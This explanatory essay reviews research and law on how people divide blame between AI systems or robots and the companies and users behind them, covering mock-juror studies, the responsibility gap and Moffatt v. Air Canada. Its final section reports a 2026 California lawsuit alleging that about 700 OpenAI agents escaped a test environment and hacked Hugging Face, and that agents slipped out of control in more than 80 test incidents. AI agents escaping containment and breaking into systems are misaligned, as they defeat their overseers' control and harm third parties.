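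Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, also found a link between bad behaviour and perceived intention. Thirty people learned invented stories about humanoid robots, such as one that reports children to the secret police and one that assembles orders in a warehouse. They rated the badly behaved robots about 10 points more intentional than the neutral ones on a 100-point scale. Good behaviour made no significant difference.

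Maier and colleagues also recorded the participants' brain activity with scalp electrodes. The bad stories changed a response associated with seeing faces, less than a fifth of a second after a robot's face appeared. They didn't change a fast emotional response that similar stories about humans usually affect. Maier and colleagues conclude that people quickly read intentions into a robot's face but react to it less emotionally than to a person's.

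None of these experiments measured blame. They also varied whether a robot behaved badly or whether a victim was visibly hurt, rather than how much damage a robot did. Evidence on the amount of damage is thinner and inconsistent. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a team that falsified customers' finances with one that put the wrong numbers on files, and the human's share of responsibility was about the same in both cases. That doesn't rule out an effect, because worse harm could make people blame both team members more without changing how they divide the blame.

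Stuart and Kneer found that participants blamed the robot less when the polluted water made people ill than when rain prevented any harm, the reverse of the prediction. They suggest that after a real injury people look for a human who can answer for it, so they stop treating the robot as a culprit. The difference was only just significant when the robot knew the risk (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't. In the mushroom study, participants who considered the poisoning more severe blamed the AI slightly more, but they also blamed themselves more.

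People may attribute more moral agency to an AI system that can do harm, even before it hurts anyone. In the survey of AI systems, Cicero ranked first for agency but scored lower for moral agency than the Tesla self-driving car, which got 55 out of 100. This may be because a car can kill someone and a program that plays a board game can't, but the survey didn't measure how dangerous participants thought each system was, so other explanations are possible.

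## Does blaming the machine let people and companies off?

In the first of the article's two boxes, Bigman and colleagues warn that people's willingness to blame a robot could protect its owners. They give the example of a soldier who commits an atrocity and blames the officer who ordered it, while the officer points out that somebody else pulled the trigger. They think such excuses can work because responsibility is often "a zero-sum game". The more of it people assign to the proximal agent, who directly carries out the harm, the less they assign to the distal agent, who ordered the harm or built or directed the proximal agent.

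As drones and self-driving cars spread, the agent that directly causes harm will more often be a machine. Humans will still program and direct it, but companies and governments could blame the machine when something goes wrong. If the five features make people blame robots more, they could also make people blame the robots' owners less.

Bigman and colleagues cite only one source for the zero-sum claim, *The Mind Club*, a 2016 book that Kurt Gray wrote with the psychologist Daniel Wegner. The example of the soldiers fits the claim poorly, because a court can convict both the soldier and the officer, and neither conviction makes the other person less guilty.

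### A gap or an escape?

Philosophers had already raised a related worry. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning can't fully do either. If the machine isn't a fit target for blame, nobody is. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued similarly that if an autonomous weapon chose to commit a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmer, the commanding officer or the weapon. He concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

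Bigman and colleagues describe a different problem from the "responsibility gap", a term they never use. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract on moral judgment and robots, gives an example in which an AI tool wrongly marks an arriving hospital patient as low priority and the patient dies. Suppose the hospital's managers knew that the tool often made this mistake. They deserve blame, but they escape it if the public blames the tool instead. This is the danger described in the box. Suppose instead that everyone tested and supervised the tool carefully, and it failed in a way nobody could have predicted. Matthias would say that nobody deserves the blame. Experiments can show whether people let the managers off, but not whether the managers deserved blame.

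Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, for example, the philosopher of technology Jan Wasserziehr argues that AI can't be morally responsible because it is a tool that people built with their own interests in mind, and that treating it as human makes it easier for those people to dodge responsibility. Makers who can't predict what a machine will do can still know that it is unpredictable and decide to release it anyway. Similarly, a drug company is responsible for how it tested a new drug, even though it can't predict which patients will react badly.

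This reply works well when somebody was careless, but less well for the hospital that took every reasonable precaution. Someone who denies the gap could call that death an accident, since careful surgeons lose patients too. People may accept that nobody was to blame if they think of the machine as a faulty thermometer, but if they think it chose to send the patient to the back of the queue, they may feel that a wrong was done and look for a culprit.

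### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

Asking participants to divide 100 points of responsibility is a poor test of the zero-sum claim, because giving more to a machine always means giving less to somebody else. Letting them rate each party separately is a fairer test.

Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) reports three studies that used both methods. In the first, 180 people read about wrongdoing by AI systems, based on real incidents such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They also rated how much of a mind the AI had, on a seven-point scale. Each extra point went with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company. The programmer's and government's shares didn't change significantly.

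In the second study, Joo varied how much mind the AI seemed to have. The 163 participants read about an AI that decided who got vaccinated first or one that censored important news. Some read about a plain program, while others read about an AI with a name, an age and hobbies. In the vaccine story, this was "Tay", a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. Participants saw more mind in the AI with a personal profile and blamed it more. But this time they rated each party separately, and they didn't blame the company any less. They blamed the humans slightly more, but the difference wasn't significant.

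In the third study, an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old, and Joo went back to asking participants to divide 100 percent of the blame. The company's share fell again when the AI seemed to have more of a mind. That result is fragile because there were only 101 participants and Joo used a one-tailed test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction (p = 0.045). A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09, which is not significant by the usual standard. In all three studies, participants blamed the company more than the AI.

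Part of the apparent shift therefore comes from the way Joo asked the question. The shift can still matter, because some real decisions also involve fixed totals, as when a jury divides fault by percentages. But a newspaper reader can be angry at a robot without being any less angry at its maker.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found better support for a trade-off. They ran three studies with 628 participants, using cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and were no more lenient towards machines than towards humans. In the third study, more blame for either the human or the machine went with less blame for the other.

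However, these humans and machines were acting side by side, whereas Bigman and colleagues are concerned with the human behind the machine. If a human driver and a self-driving car collide, a mistake by one can make the other look innocent. But the car's mistake may make its manufacturer look worse, because the manufacturer built the car. Joo cites earlier research in which people placed more blame on some of the parties behind a vehicle, such as manufacturers and governments, when the vehicle was more autonomous.

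Blame also doesn't always shift evenly. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to their hacking story, participants blamed the user less but blamed the AI hardly any less.

### Where does the blame go when the machine can't take it?

Under American law, an AI system can't be a defendant or pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to the blame jurors would have given it. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors, and each judged two of four cases of accidental harm involving AI: a fake kidnapping by scammers who cloned a voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, the leak of an author's manuscript, and the deletion of business data.

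The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the data and didn't blame the company separately, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Bigman and colleagues warned about this reasoning. Others saw the AI's fault as a reason to look at the company, and one wrote that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

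Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that the AI could bear no legal fault and asked them to divide the 100 percent again. Three jurors who had given identical first answers in the manuscript case, with 15 percent for the AI, reassigned that share very differently.

| Fault assigned (percent) | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
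| Juror A's second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | Not allowed |
| Juror B's second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | Not allowed |
| Juror C's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | Not allowed |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B spread it among the three remaining parties in proportion to the fault they already had. Those parties had 85 points between them, so dividing each share by 0.85 brings the total back to 100 and gives the company 47. Juror C gave the victim and the user 25 more points in total, 15 from the AI and 10 from the company.

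Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when it goes to the victim or the user instead of the company, and they measure this in two ways. If the company should take all of the AI's fault, jurors B and C both leaked some blame. By that measure, there was leakage in 71 of 97 cases (73 percent). If the fair result is to scale up everyone's share, only juror C leaked blame. By that measure, there was leakage in 26 of 95 cases (27 percent).

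The lower figure is better evidence that people shield companies. The higher one counts jurors as having favoured the company even if they treated everyone alike, which makes sense only if the company ought to answer for everything its AI does. One legal argument for that view is that employers generally have to answer for their employees' negligence at work. But Nguyen and colleagues don't endorse the view, and they wrote two of the four cases so that the company had done nothing to cause the harm.

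Even the 27 percent may overstate the effect of removing the AI from the list. No comparison group of jurors answered twice with the AI still listed, so some of these changes may be second thoughts. The experiment also can't show whether naming the AI as a possible culprit reduced the company's share, because every juror began with the AI on the list.

The results don't clearly support the idea that people blame an AI because they see a mind in it. Across participants, the AI's share of fault correlated only 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero, and the data rule out one above about 0.3. But Nguyen and colleagues had asked participants to rate the agency and experience of AI systems they used in daily life, not the ones in the stories, and two thirds gave those systems the lowest possible score for experience. Joo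 varied the mind of the AI in the story and did find an effect on blame.

### Biased algorithms and manual modes

Bigman and two of his three co-authors later studied a case in which a company might benefit from using a machine. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reported eight studies, most of them about a technology company whose screening process gave women low scores. People were less outraged when an algorithm did the scoring than when a human recruiter did. The difference appeared again in five replications, including one with 1,503 people in Britain, and ranged from about a quarter to four fifths of a standard deviation.

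In the last study, 225 men from the United States and Canada read that rejected women were suing the company for intentional discrimination. They rated the company's liability at 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had scored the applicants and 67 when a recruiter had. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that the difference arose largely because people thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice. The algorithm seems to have shielded the company in a different way from the one the 2019 article predicted. People assigned less blame overall, rather than shifting it from the company to the algorithm.

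If blame simply moves from owner to machine, a machine that seems to have more of a mind should protect its owner from more of the blame. But if a company benefits because its algorithm seems mindless, a machine that seems capable of prejudice should protect the company less. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested part of this by describing the algorithm to some people as humanlike, with tastes and opinions of its own. Those people thought it more prejudiced (60 out of 100, compared with 46 in the other group) but were no more outraged (52 in both groups). The researchers suggest that a humanlike description also makes people more forgiving, which may have offset the effect of the algorithm seeming more prejudiced.

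The lower liability rating isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Participants had read that this kind of lawsuit requires proof of intentional prejudice, and a biased algorithm is weaker evidence of such prejudice than a biased recruiter. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues say they don't consider the reduced outrage irrational.

Using an algorithm didn't always reduce outrage at the company. In another of the studies, people rated their outrage at the company before and after they learned about the discrimination. Outrage was initially higher at the company that used an algorithm, at 24 out of 100 compared with 11 for the company with a recruiter, because people disliked the idea of an algorithm screening applicants. Afterwards the scores were 65 and 60, which is not a significant difference. When people read that the algorithm came from a software firm known for treating women badly, they were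 also as outraged as they were at a human recruiter.

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, including Gray and Bigman, studied machines that let a person take over in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024). People wanted this option even when the AI was more efficient and the option cost extra. But when the AI made a mistake, observers blamed the human more if a manual mode existed, even if the human had no time or ability to use it. Arnestad and colleagues examined two possible explanations: the option makes the human seem more of a cause of the harm, and it makes people imagine how the human could have prevented it.

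A carmaker could therefore add a manual mode that no driver could use in time, and the driver might get more of the blame for a crash. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. Similarly, Nyilasy and colleagues found that people held a human on a loan team more responsible when the other team member was an AI. A machine could shield the company that made it while exposing the person using it to more blame, whereas Bigman and colleagues wrote in 2019 about robots shielding "their human creators and owners".

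### Can a company use this defence in court?

Air Canada tried something close to blaming the machine in a dispute over a refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even after travelling. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. It then argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

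In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect treating its chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages, interest and fees. Rivers didn't need to consider how autonomous the chatbot was or seemed to be.

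California has since written a similar rule into law. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the person suing may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

It rules out the most direct way of blaming the machine but leaves two others available. Defendants can still present evidence about foreseeability, so a company can argue that nobody could have predicted what its AI did, which is close to Matthias's reason for thinking there is a responsibility gap. Defendants can also present evidence that somebody else was at fault, including the user. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that some jurors will be receptive to this, since juror C moved blame from the AI to the victim and the user without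 any lawyer suggesting it.

As a partial remedy, Nguyen and colleagues propose letting the victim collect full compensation from either the company or the user if both were careless. The victim would then lose nothing if jurors put most of the blame on a user who can't pay. But the rule wouldn't help when jurors shift blame to the victim, because that reduces the compensation. The European Union has gone further by making companies strictly liable for defective AI products released on or after 9 December 2026, so victims don't have to prove negligence. Rules like this can get victims compensated without settling who deserves moral blame.

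California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with limited human direction. These agents had much more independence than Air Canada's chatbot. OpenAI was testing them in July when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes an attack by about 700 agents that lasted roughly two and a half days. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the system hacked Hugging Face "on its own".

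Bonta is suing the company all the same, accusing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC of endangering the public and misleading it about safety. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, and any profits from the alleged violations. In the reply that Boone quotes, OpenAI's spokesperson didn't blame the agents but said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge and that the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out.

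Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If he is right, this isn't a case of Matthias's gap, however independently the agents acted. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. How strongly these incidents support Bonta's claim depends partly on how many happened before July.
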